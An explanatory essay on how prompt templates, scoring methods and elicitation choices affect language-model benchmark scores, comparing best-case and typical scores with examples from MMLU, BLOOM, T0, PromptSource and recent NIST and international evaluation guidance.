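# Choosing prompts for fair evaluation of language models

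## What is an evaluation prompt, and which choices does it contain?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. A program gives each item to the model, compares the model's answer with the known one and reports a score, usually the share of items the model got right. A language model works on text, so somebody first has to write out each item as text, which is called the evaluation prompt. Most of the prompt stays the same from item to item, and this fixed part, with slots for whatever changes, is the prompt template.

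Many benchmarks do not come with a prompt template. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) draw on three years of developing an evaluation harness, which is software that builds the prompts, runs the model and computes the score. They point out that several popular benchmarks are older than the practice of prompting a model, so evaluators had to add templates later and did so in different ways. In their own tests, switching between two common prompt styles changed some models' scores by more than 20 percentage points.

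### From dataset row to prompt

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, gives an example from ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The dataset row contains a question about the main material of Earth's core, four options (basalt, iron, magma and quartz) and the correct answer, iron. The evaluator, or whoever wrote the evaluation harness, decides everything else.

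Some of the choices are tiny. The question can follow "Question:" or "Q:". The options can be labeled "A." or "(A)", or sit between markup tags. Their order can also vary, and AISI's *Solvers*, a page from the manual of the UK AI Security Institute's harness Inspect, describes a setting that shuffles the options and updates the answer key to match. Even a space can matter, because models process text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and a letter at the start of a line is often a different token from the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues put a space in front of every label so that the "B" in the list of options and the "B" in the answer are the same token.

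The evaluator can put an instruction and some solved examples above the question. The instruction states the task or the subject. A prompt with no solved examples is called zero-shot, and one with a few, often five, is called few-shot. The evaluator also chooses which examples to use and in what order. Gu and colleagues picked five by hand for each benchmark and balanced the answers, to avoid a set in which four of the five answers are A.

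The evaluator can also use chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. To elicit this reasoning, the evaluator either includes worked steps in the solved examples or asks the model for them.

Developers train chat models on conversations, so the harness has to present the prompt as a user's message. It may put a system prompt in front, a separate message that sets the model's general behaviour. The generation settings include the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token. The last step is grading, and the template has to prompt an answer that the grading rule can use, such as one containing a letter if the rule looks for a letter.

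### One question in three templates

How an evaluator fills in these choices depends mostly on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests. For a base model, the simplest template is a bare continuation, often called the cloze form:

```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
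Answer:
```

The harness attaches "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" to this text in turn and records the probability the model assigns to each. The options never appear together in the prompt, so the phrase "which of the following" refers to nothing. Gu and colleagues call this form unnatural for such questions and note that it cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

The second template lists the options and shows the model what an answer looks like. It follows the prompt that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, wrote for MMLU, their benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. The solved example here is made up, and the options of the real question are in shuffled order:

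```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about science.

Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar?
A. oxygen
B. helium
C. carbon dioxide
D. hydrogen
Answer: C

[four more solved questions]

Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
A. quartz
B. iron
C. basalt
D. magma
Answer:
```

When the options are lettered, the model can answer with a single letter, but it must have learned to connect each option with its label, and weak base models have not. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 throughout its training. On the lettered form of MMLU, it did no better than guessing until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, though its scores on the bare continuation form already showed that it knew some of the answers. Later in training, the lettered form gave the higher score. So Gu and colleagues run both forms on every model and keep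 the better result.

An instruction-tuned model can take a plain request:

```
Solve the following multiple choice problem. Think step by step, then
finish with a line that reads "Answer:" and the letter of your choice.
```

Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
A. quartz
B. iron
C. basalt
D. magma
```

There are no solved examples, and the output is a paragraph or more of text with a letter somewhere near the end.

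### From output to score

The bare continuation and the five-example prompt usually go with log-likelihood scoring, which takes as the model's answer the option to which the model gives the highest probability. The model generates no text. For a prompt *x* and an option *a* made up of *m* tokens, the harness adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

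In the lettered form, the options are the letters A to D, each normally one token. In the cloze form, they are whole answers of different lengths, and short answers have an advantage because every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. Evaluators correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of characters in the option, or by subtracting the log-probability that the option has without the question. The correction can change the answer. In an invented example, "iron" is one token with probability 0.20, and "basalt" is two tokens with probabilities 0.12 and 0.95. Iron has the higher sum (−1.61 against −2.17), but basalt has the higher score per character (−0.36 against −0.40). Gu and colleagues prescribe division by characters for ARC-Easy and the subtraction for the harder ARC-Challenge.

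The other main method has the model generate an answer and then grades the text. This is closer to how people use models, and it is often the only option because many companies that sell access to a model do not reveal its token probabilities. But a correct answer can take many forms ("B", "(B) iron", "It's mostly iron"), and a program has to recognise them all. Answer extraction does this with fixed rules, typically a search pattern for a letter after a set phrase. Templates often include an instruction to use exactly that phrase, and the template that the Allen Institute for AI used to test its Tülu 3 models includes it twice, before and after the question. The alternative is an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the answer or only finds the final answer in the text. A judge can handle more varied phrasing, but it needs its own prompt, and somebody has to choose the wording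 of that too. Answer extraction and LLM judges both make mistakes, which can raise or lower the model's score.

With every item graded, accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. A model that solves 137 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has an accuracy of 83.5%. How precise is that figure? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error then estimates how far the score would typically move with a different draw. For items marked simply right or wrong, with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is

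$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 2.9 percentage points in the HumanEval example. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from about 78% to 89%.

This interval accounts for the random choice of questions but not the choice of prompt, and another template could easily give a score outside it. Generated answers also vary when the temperature is above zero. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Lambert gives figures from the development of the Olmo 3 models, for which his team ran each benchmark three times on 14 models. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

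People often care more about which model comes out ahead than about the scores themselves. Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, measures how far two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six small Norwegian base models under two evaluation set-ups and found a tau of −0.6. Six models make 15 pairs, so if there were no ties, the set-ups disagreed about 12 of them. The models differed only in their training text, and the text that looked best under one set-up looked worst under the other. The set-ups differed in their prompts, with one using the cloze form and the other the lettered form, and also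 in how they normalised, scored and averaged.

### How the conventions changed

The practice of few-shot prompting comes from base models. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest base model, on MMLU. It scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% with five examples, while random guessing scores 25%. The examples helped because a base model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text should come next. Including worked reasoning in the examples then raised scores on mathematics, and evaluators soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt had much the same effect.

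Instruction tuning made the examples less necessary from about 2021, but evaluators were slow to drop them. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, recalls that its test suite still mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts in the summer of 2024. He says evaluators generally moved to zero-shot prompts in early 2025 and that few-shot prompts for instruction-tuned models are now very rare. In the notes to *simple-evals*, the code behind its published scores, OpenAI had described few-shot prompts and role-play openings, such as telling the model it is an expert programmer, as carryovers from base models and from models that followed instructions badly. OpenAI believed that a short zero-shot request with room for reasoning better reflected realistic use, but it cited no data on how people write prompts.

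Evaluating reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, involves fewer choices about wording, but sampling settings matter more. OpenAI's notes list no system prompt for its o-series because those models did not support one. Lambert writes that reasoning models need a temperature above zero for their best scores, and that the makers of the Qwen models warn users against always taking the most probable token.

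When a model runs as an agent, the prompt is one part of a larger program. An agent works on a task, such as repairing software, over many steps and with tools. The program around the model, called the agent scaffold, supplies the tools, keeps the memory and writes much of the text that the model receives. AISI built Inspect so that either a single model call or a whole agent can produce the answer. The scaffold can decide the result. Lambert cites an extreme case from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one environment without a scaffold and 97.1% with a hand-built one.

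Even a plain request can be worded in many ways. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) uses several templates for the same four-option questions. One presents a problem to solve and asks which option is correct, another is written in the voice of a person who is hesitating between the four options and wants advice, and a third gives just the question and a list. Another template has the wrong options as its target, but it is easy to rule out because it is labelled as a different task from the one intended for the dataset. The others all ask for the same answer, yet a model may well score differently on each, so an evaluator has to decide which of the many prompts for the same task should count.

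## Should an evaluation report a model's best score or its typical score?

An evaluator with several reasonable prompts for the same task can publish the highest score that any of them produces, called the best-case score. Or the evaluator can run prompts that ordinary users might write and publish the average or median, called the typical score. Both practices have serious defenders, and much of their disagreement comes from wanting to use the score for different purposes.

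### BLOOM's argument for the typical score

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, made an early case for the typical score. BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers, built and publicly released BLOOM, a base model with 176 billion parameters. The researchers wrote their evaluation prompts before the release and did not refine them on any model. Each prompt was worded in a way that a person thought was reasonable for the task. They wanted to simulate the results "that a new user could expect from BLOOM", with either no solved examples or one in the prompt.

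Le Scao and colleagues gave three reasons for not reporting best-case scores, and the reasons are not equally strong.

Best-case scores are harder to reproduce systematically. Anyone can rerun a published prompt, but the search that found it is hard to standardise. One engineer might try six wordings in an afternoon and another might try six hundred in a week, and they would probably end up with different prompts and different scores. The UK AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, describes elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the full extent of an ability, as "part science, part craft". It adds that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

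Better records can fix part of this. The institute wrote its protocol to make such experiments more reproducible, and an automatic search with fixed data, a fixed budget and a fixed random seed is fairly easy to repeat. But the result of even a perfectly documented search depends on its budget, since trying more prompts can only raise the best score found. Drawing more prompts from the same source makes an average more precise but doesn't tend to raise it. So a best-case score means little unless the evaluator also reports the search budget.

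Le Scao and colleagues also thought that a best-case score was "arguably" less representative of how the model works in the average setting. This is right for a person who writes one prompt and accepts the first answer, but many people reword a request when the answer is bad. The average score over BLOOM's prompts may also have been higher than a new user would get, because several reviewers had checked each prompt for quality and consistency.

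The last reason was that a best-case score does not represent true zero-shot learning, where no labelled data is available. The winning prompt may contain no solved examples, but an evaluator needs labelled examples to find out which of twenty prompts scores highest. This is hard to dispute, but it is only an objection to calling the score "zero-shot". A company with 500 labelled customer questions is not in a zero-shot setting and has no reason to evaluate models as if it were.

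Users can also improve on their first prompt without searching over labelled data. When BLOOM translated without a solved example, it often wrote in the wrong language or kept writing after the translation should have ended. A user who asks for Hindi and gets English can see the mistake without an answer key and will probably try another wording, so a realistic prompt could be someone's third attempt.

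### OpenAI's plain requests

OpenAI chose plain zero-shot requests in *simple-evals* for a similar reason, to reflect realistic use. BigScience ran several prompts per task on its English classification tests, which showed how much the scores varied, while OpenAI's notes describe one style of request. A single plausible prompt is just one of the many that users write, so its score could be well above or below the average.

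The results table in the repository also mixes scores from different sources. OpenAI lists the system prompt for its own chat models, but for models from Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google it lists reported scores and gives the prompt as "unknown". On MMLU, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o has 88.7%, Llama 3.1 405b has 88.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 88.3%. The differences are small, and readers can't tell from the table whether the other developers used a plain request or the best prompt they could find.

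A model's typical and best scores can differ because of its settings as well as the wording of the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 67.6% on GPQA at low reasoning effort, 74.9% at the default medium level and 77.2% at high. Most people probably use the default, so 74.9% is the natural candidate for a typical score and 77.2% for a best-case score.

### Why evaluators look for the best score

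People who build products on a model rarely stop at their first prompt. They read some outputs, fix what went wrong and repeat until the results are good enough to ship, so the score from an untuned prompt describes a set-up they won't use.

Weak prompts can also hide abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluation bodies, says in *Best Practice* that an evaluator learns little about what a model could do with a suitable prompt by using one that works badly on it. For example, an evaluator who had tested the partly trained OLMo-7B-0424 only on lettered questions would have concluded that it had none of the knowledge being tested, although its results on the cloze form showed otherwise.

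Underestimates are most worrying in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. The AI Security Institute argues that these tests must measure the upper limit of a model's abilities, because a skilled attacker will not settle for the first prompt. Its elicitation methods include prompting the model to plan or to break the task into parts, and giving it tools such as a command line or internet access. Testers can also generate many answers and keep the best one, put the model in an agent scaffold, or have several copies of it criticise each other's work.

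According to research the institute cites, such methods can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An evaluator who skips them could therefore rate a model as if its developer had trained it with a small fraction of the compute. The estimate covers tools and scaffolds as well as prompts, so we cannot infer from it how much improved wording alone would help.

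One successful prompt proves that a model can do a task, but even a thousand failed prompts don't prove that it can't, because another prompt might work. Suppose a model writes a working exploit under one prompt out of fifty. Its average success rate is only 2%, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time.

### What official guidance recommends

Government bodies have started to write down which approach fits which purpose. On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invites comments until March 31.

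Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that one of NIST's central recommendations is to begin by documenting what the evaluation should measure and how people will use the results. The draft also contains principles for designing the procedure, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. External validity means that test results carry over to real use, which favours realistic prompts. Performance optimization, NIST's term for elicitation, favours tuned prompts. A single score often can't satisfy both principles, so the evaluator has to settle the purpose first.

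NIST accepts that an average is the wrong thing to report for some purposes. According to a line the Princeton researchers quote from the draft, high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which NIST classes as an emerging practice. The meaning of "worst case" depends on the task. For the public, it is the model's highest score in a test of whether it can help to build a weapon, but its lowest score in a test of its medical advice.

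The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a separate design principle and to recommend that evaluators report worst-case outcomes next to averages. They had tested 14 models as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents often coped with technical faults such as timeouts, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail or take different actions. The researchers' request is a fair criticism of both sides of the argument, because a model can have a high best score and a good average and still fail badly for some users.

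The international network's guidance is more detailed on elicitation. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The AI Security Institute announced the guidance on July 23, 2026, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), as the network's first of this kind. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it builds on NIST's work. Its links to NIST AI 800-2 still lead to the January draft, so the final version had probably not come out by July 23.

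The network separates grading answers from obtaining them, which people often treat together. Grading should always be the same for every model, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from the graders. How the evaluator obtains answers, including the prompt and settings, can vary with the goal. To find out whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model, the evaluator should hold prompts and settings constant. To find out what a model is capable of, the evaluator has to create the conditions in which that model does its best. For a customer-facing product, the prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty should resemble real use as far as is practical.

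Elicitation has a broader meaning in this document than in most discussions of safety. The network defines it as bringing out a model's abilities to the level that matters for the evaluation, which need not be the upper limit. An evaluator who wants typical performance still has to check that the set-up isn't lowering the model's performance in ways that real use wouldn't. For example, a badly configured chat template could lower every score, and the average over a hundred realistic prompts would then be too low by roughly the same amount.

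Elicitation can also go too far. The network warns that an evaluator who does too little will underestimate the model, and that one who tunes too closely to the test items will misjudge it as well. Its main safeguard is to divide the items into separate sets:

- two to five items for trying things out by hand
- typically 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings
- typically 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning

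It calls failing to separate tuning data from reporting data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

These percentages are a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they make the final score much less precise. If an evaluator keeps a quarter of HumanEval's 164 problems for the final score, it rests on only 41 problems. At the 83.5% accuracy of the earlier example, the standard error doubles to 5.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 95%, which is too wide to separate most competing models. The network notes that the number of tuning items usually matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share.

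The network suggests reporting mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It doesn't say how an evaluator should find out what real prompts look like, which makes the advice on typical performance hard to follow.

### The maximum and the mean

It helps to define the two scores precisely. Take a prompt population, meaning a set of prompts together with how often people use each one. Let *q(p)* be the share of uses that prompt *p* accounts for, and let *s(p)* be the accuracy that the model would have with that prompt on an unlimited supply of questions. The typical score, in its average form, and the best-case score are then

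$$\mu = \sum_{p} q(p)\,s(p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M = \max_{p}\, s(p)$$

How often users write each prompt affects the mean μ but not the maximum *M*, where a prompt that one user in a million writes counts as much as the most common one. The mean can't exceed the maximum, but otherwise you can infer very little about one from the other.

Suppose 99% of users write prompts that give a model 70% accuracy, and the other 1% include a phrase that raises it to 95%. The mean accuracy is 70.25% and the maximum is 95%. If nobody used the phrase, both would be 70%. Its use by 1% of users therefore raises the maximum by 25 points but the mean by only a quarter of a point, which is too small a difference for any ordinary benchmark to detect.

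Reporting the best result from a small random sample of prompts doesn't solve this. An evaluator who draws five prompts from this population has about a 5% chance of including one with the helpful phrase, and it takes about 300 prompts to raise that chance to 95%. People who want the maximum therefore search for it deliberately. But a deliberate search doesn't measure how common the winning prompt is, and that prompt may even fall outside the population, because an automatic optimiser can produce wording that no user would ever write.

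The choice of quantity can also decide which model looks better. Here are two invented models, which an evaluator has tested with ten equally common prompts:

| | Score with each of nine prompts | Score with the tenth | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 72% | 70.2% | 72% |
| Model B | 62% | 85% | 64.3% | 85% |

Model A leads by about six points on mean score, while Model B leads by 13 points on maximum score. Better statistics would not resolve this difference, because neither result is an error. Model A is better for people who write an ordinary prompt, and Model B is better for people who know about the tenth prompt.

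Evaluators also cannot observe *s(p)* directly. They only see a score on a limited number of questions, which depends partly on luck. Suppose that a model guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions, independently under each of five prompts. Its true accuracy is 50% under every prompt, but the best of the five scores will be about 56% on average. With twenty prompts, it will be about 59%. On several language-understanding tasks, Le Scao and colleagues found that their best prompts beat chance while the average stayed close to it. They attributed the best prompts' success mainly to statistical variation.

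The highest score an evaluator has seen can be too low if the search missed a stronger prompt, or too high if the winning prompt did well by chance. The evaluator can remove the effect of chance by running the winning prompt again on held-out questions, but this won't reveal any stronger prompt that the search missed.

### A company, a regulator and a casual user

Which of these numbers somebody needs depends on what they will do with the model.

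A company that wants to answer customers' questions automatically might have some labelled examples and an engineer who can spend two weeks on the prompt. It should care about the best score the engineer can reach in that time on the company's own questions, with some of them held out for the final test. In the table above, Model B would be the better choice if the engineer could find a prompt like the tenth. The company might not be able to match a maximum achieved by a developer with a large team and a month to spare, and a typical score from untuned prompts would put Model A first.

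But the company controls only part of the text. Its engineer writes the instructions, and customers write the messages as they like. So the company needs a mixture of the two quantities. It should average each candidate set of instructions' score over realistic customer messages and choose the set with the highest average. If the engineer tests only on tidy messages written in the office, the winning instructions could do badly with real ones.

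What counts as best also depends on the business. The network gives the example of a hiring tool. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, another about filtering out unqualified ones. A prompt that makes the model rate candidates more generously would help the first employer and hurt the second. A published best-case score is usually based on a measure chosen in advance, often plain accuracy, so it can help a company shortlist models but not make the final choice.

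A safety regulator who asks whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack needs the model's best score, because underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it. An underestimate may lead to the release of a dangerous model with too little protection, whereas the developer may only have to add some unnecessary safeguards if the estimate is too high.

A model's upper limit depends on who is using it. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. An amateur may know a few tricks from the internet, while a state agency can build elaborate software around the model. A regulator can test for a separate limit for each type of attacker, with more effort and better tools for the stronger ones. The institute also thinks that elicitation experiments could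 help forecast future capabilities, which is another reason to test beyond what an amateur could do today.

Even the best single prompt's score can understate what an attacker could achieve. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a test with one prompt and the other half with another. Each prompt scores 50%, but an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can try both and solve every task. With computer attacks, it is often obvious whether an attempt has worked. In that case, the regulator should count a task as solved if the model solves it with any of the prompts, within the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

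No search over prompts can prove that a model lacks an ability, so how convincing a low score is depends on how hard the testers tried to raise it. The regulator needs to know how many prompts they tried, who wrote them, which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. A model that refuses to answer scores zero, and a tester could mistake the refusal for a lack of ability. The network mentions reducing refusals as one reason to adjust prompts when an evaluator wants to measure the upper limit of a model's ability.

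The same regulator might also ask how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to ordinary people, which a maximum score doesn't measure. If one strange prompt produces terrible advice, the regulator still needs to know whether anybody writes such prompts. For this question, the evaluation should report an average over what people actually ask, ideally with the worst results listed separately.

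Someone who uses a chatbot for help with a tax form has no labelled data and doesn't plan to optimise their prompt. They need the typical score, and in the invented example they should pick Model A. A leaderboard of best-case scores would lead them to choose Model B, which would give them 62% accuracy unless they happened to write the tenth prompt.

Even the typical score is only a first estimate of how well a model will do for one person. Somebody who always writes short, misspelled requests will see how the model does on those requests, which may differ from its average. If Model A's scores vary little between prompts, its average is a good prediction for almost any user, but if they vary a lot, the user would also want to know how the model does with prompts like their own.

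The typical score also depends on who counts as a typical user. Professional programmers, schoolchildren and people writing in their second language phrase the same question differently, and a model's average score could differ between these groups. An evaluator who publishes a typical score is making a claim about some group's prompts, even if the evaluator wrote all the test prompts.

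## Where do evaluators get reasonable prompts?

An evaluator who wants a typical score needs a set of prompts that people might plausibly write. The quickest way to get one is to write a few yourself, but one person's prompts tend to resemble each other, and nobody else can reproduce the scores without the exact text. Around 2021, researchers began to build shared prompt libraries. One of these is PromptSource, which is both a program for writing prompts and the repository that holds them. Bach, Sanh and colleagues, who helped build the collection for BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, described it in *PromptSource* (2022) as the largest public collection of English prompts at the time.

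### How PromptSource works

PromptSource treats a prompt as a small function that takes one row of a dataset and returns two pieces of text, the input for the model and the target (the correct answer). Bach and colleagues first tried ordinary Python code for these functions, but a program that can do anything is hard for others to analyse. Fixed rules were too limited for the wide range of datasets. They settled on Jinja, a templating language that programmers use for web pages. Double braces mark a slot for a field of the dataset, and three vertical bars separate the input from the target.

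This template is for RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second:

```
Suppose {{premise}} Can we infer that "{{hypothesis}}"? Yes or no?
|||
{% if label != -1 %}{{ answer_choices[label] }}{% endif %}
```

A separate field lists the answer choices, here "Yes" and "No". The label in the dataset picks one of them, counting from zero, and a label of −1 means that the answer isn't available. One row of RTE has a headline as its premise, a shorter headline as its hypothesis and the label 1. Filled in, the template gives:

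```
Input:   Suppose No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet.
         Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in
         Iraq."? Yes or no?
Target:  No
```

The template reads well, but the filled version has a capital letter mid-sentence and a full stop just before the question mark. Few people would type it like that. PromptSource shows authors the filled text next to the editor so they can spot such problems, but the same template has to work for every row.

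A contributor read the dataset's description and some of its rows, then drafted a template and checked it on examples. After filling in the metadata, they wrote another version. Other contributors reviewed the drafts the way programmers review each other's code, and each prompt had to pass automatic tests before it was added to the collection.

The reviewers had no numerical measure of a good prompt. Data-labeling projects can check how often two labelers agree, but Bach and colleagues wanted contributors to differ, so they asked for five to ten prompts per dataset, or more, with varied wording. The guidelines ruled out pure code and required each prompt to state the task clearly enough for an adult without special training to understand. Within those limits, contributors could be inventive. For example, one prompt for spotting duplicate questions is written in the voice of a Quora administrator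 asking whether to merge two posts.

Experience with models did influence the guidelines in one respect. In early experiments, prompts that didn't list the possible answers tended to do worse, so Bach and colleagues encouraged contributors to list them in some of their prompts. This shaped the collection much less than tuning each prompt would have, but the collection wasn't completely independent of how well prompts worked.

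The metadata include the prompt's name, the paper it came from (if any), the valid answers, whether the input lists those answers, and suitable metrics. Another field records whether the prompt asks for the dataset's original task. Evaluators need this field because contributors sometimes reversed the task, for example by giving the model an answer and asking for a question.

By January 2022 the collection had 2,052 English prompts for 170 datasets. Almost 50 people from ten countries had contributed, but they were mostly researchers, and they borrowed a lot from published work. Seven of the ten templates for RTE are credited to earlier papers, four of them to the same one. The collection is therefore a good record of how researchers in 2021 thought one should prompt a language model, but it is much less clear whether it shows how anyone else would.

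### Testing T0 on every wording

BigScience used the collection to train T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on dozens of datasets in prompted form. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* evaluates T0 on 11 datasets from four kinds of task that it had not trained on. For each dataset, the researchers ran every prompt in the collection that asked for the dataset's original task, and reported the median score and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores). They didn't select a best prompt, in order to keep the test zero-shot.

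On RTE, where guessing gives about 50%, T0 had a median accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 51.8% for the model it was built from. Training on more wordings also helped. A version trained on an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset had a higher median than a version trained on one prompt per dataset on eight of the 11 datasets, and a narrower range on seven.

The researchers also ran GPT-3 on the ten RTE prompts. OpenAI had published a result of 63.5% for one of them. That prompt now gave 58.8%, and the other nine gave results close to chance, with a median of 53.0%. An evaluator would therefore have found almost no ability at this task with any prompt except OpenAI's. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had tuned its prompts manually and reported the result for the best one.

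"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" concluded that T0 could be more robust to wording than GPT-3, but T0 had an advantage in this comparison. Although T0 was not trained on the RTE prompts, they came from the same collection as its training prompts, and largely the same people wrote them.

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) later tested how much this kind of familiarity helps in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write the instructions they would give an instruction-tuned model, then compared the resulting 319 instructions with wordings that five models had seen in training. All five models scored 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points lower overall with the new instructions. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, dropped 2.8 points overall and 11.4 on yes-or-no tasks.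 Its MMLU score did not drop, probably because the students' instructions for multiple-choice questions were close to the ones it had seen in training.

Sun and colleagues also found that, on seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 model did better on average with a familiar instruction for a completely different task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. They tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that much larger ones may be more robust. Still, once developers train on a public prompt library, its prompts favour their models, and an evaluator who uses it will overestimate how well those models handle unfamiliar wording.

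### What happened with BLOOM

To simulate what a new user would get from BLOOM, BigScience drew five random prompts from the collection for each task in SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, and ran every model on the same five. BLOOM and several other models scored well above chance on two tasks, BoolQ and CB. On most of the others, their average score across the prompts was near chance, so a good result from a single prompt was mostly luck. T0 was the exception and did well, but it had been trained on prompts from the collection, and BigScience warned that the comparison was not direct.

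Drawing the prompts at random was a good decision. If the researchers had picked five that looked sensible to them, or reported one prompt per task as OpenAI did for GPT-3, they could have mistaken some lucky scores for abilities.

In translation, the choice of prompt mattered for a different reason. BigScience used four prompts on WMT'14, a test set of news sentences. Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, tested these four and three others. They scored the output with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. These are BLOOM's scores from English with the four prompts, where "X" stands for the target language:

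| Prompt | French, zero-shot | French, one example | Hindi, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the following source text in English: [sentence], a good X translation is: | 15.4 | 36.4 | 1.9 |
| What is the X translation of the sentence: [sentence]? | 7.9 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| If the original version says [sentence] then the X version should say: | 22.0 | 34.2 | 2.0 |
| English: [sentence] = X: | 14.9 | 27.8 | 6.8 |

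Most people would surely ask the plain question, but without a solved example it did worst in both languages, while the stilted prompt about the "original version" did best for French. About half of the plain question's French outputs were not in French, and only ten of the 2,507 sentences meant for Hindi came out in Hindi. BLOOM only continues text, so an English question can easily lead to more English. The other three prompts stop where the translation has to start, which probably helps.

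Some of the low scores came from BLOOM not stopping after a correct translation. It often kept going, translating the sentence into Spanish, German and Italian. When Bawden and Yvon cut off everything after the first translation, the "English: … = French:" prompt rose from 14.9 to 32.2, overtaking the "original version" prompt, which reached 30.3. The plain question also improved, but only to 14.0.

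A solved example made the choice of prompt much less important. Across all seven prompts, the scores for translation into French ranged from 3.0 to 22.0 without an example and from 27.8 to 36.4 with one. A new user probably wouldn't have known to add an example, so BigScience was right to report both sets of scores. But a new user seems unlikely to have written "English: … = French:" either. That prompt follows one from a research paper on another multilingual model, and the plain question follows one from the GPT-3 paper.

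### Can people tell which prompt is reasonable?

All these prompts had passed a human reviewer, and some still failed. *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (Orlanski, 2022) tested human judgement more directly by using prompts on tasks they were never meant for. Orlanski put 95 prompts from 20 tasks into PromptSource's format, gave their slots general names so that each prompt could take a row from any of eight datasets, and ran them all on a 3-billion-parameter version of T0. Some combinations were absurd, such as a template from a word-meaning task that asked whether "math problem" had a similar meaning in sentence A, which was an arithmetic problem, and sentence B, which was a list of possible answers.

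Prompts written for a task had the highest median accuracy on only one of the eight datasets, which suggests that the people who wrote them did not know what suited the task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, the task's own prompts came last with 17.3%, below the 20% expected from guessing. On RTE, the task's own prompts reached 61.4%, while prompts written for mathematics problems reached 73.3%.

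This result is weaker than it looks, because the model could barely do several of the tasks. On WiC, the word-meaning task, every set of prompts scored within two points of the 50% expected from guessing, so the top score there means very little. On CB, which has 56 items, the task's own prompts lost by the equivalent of one item. Among about 20 sets of prompts for a task the model can't do, the task's own set will rarely score highest, however sensible it is. Orlanski also standardised how the answer choices appeared, so he did not test the prompts exactly as written.

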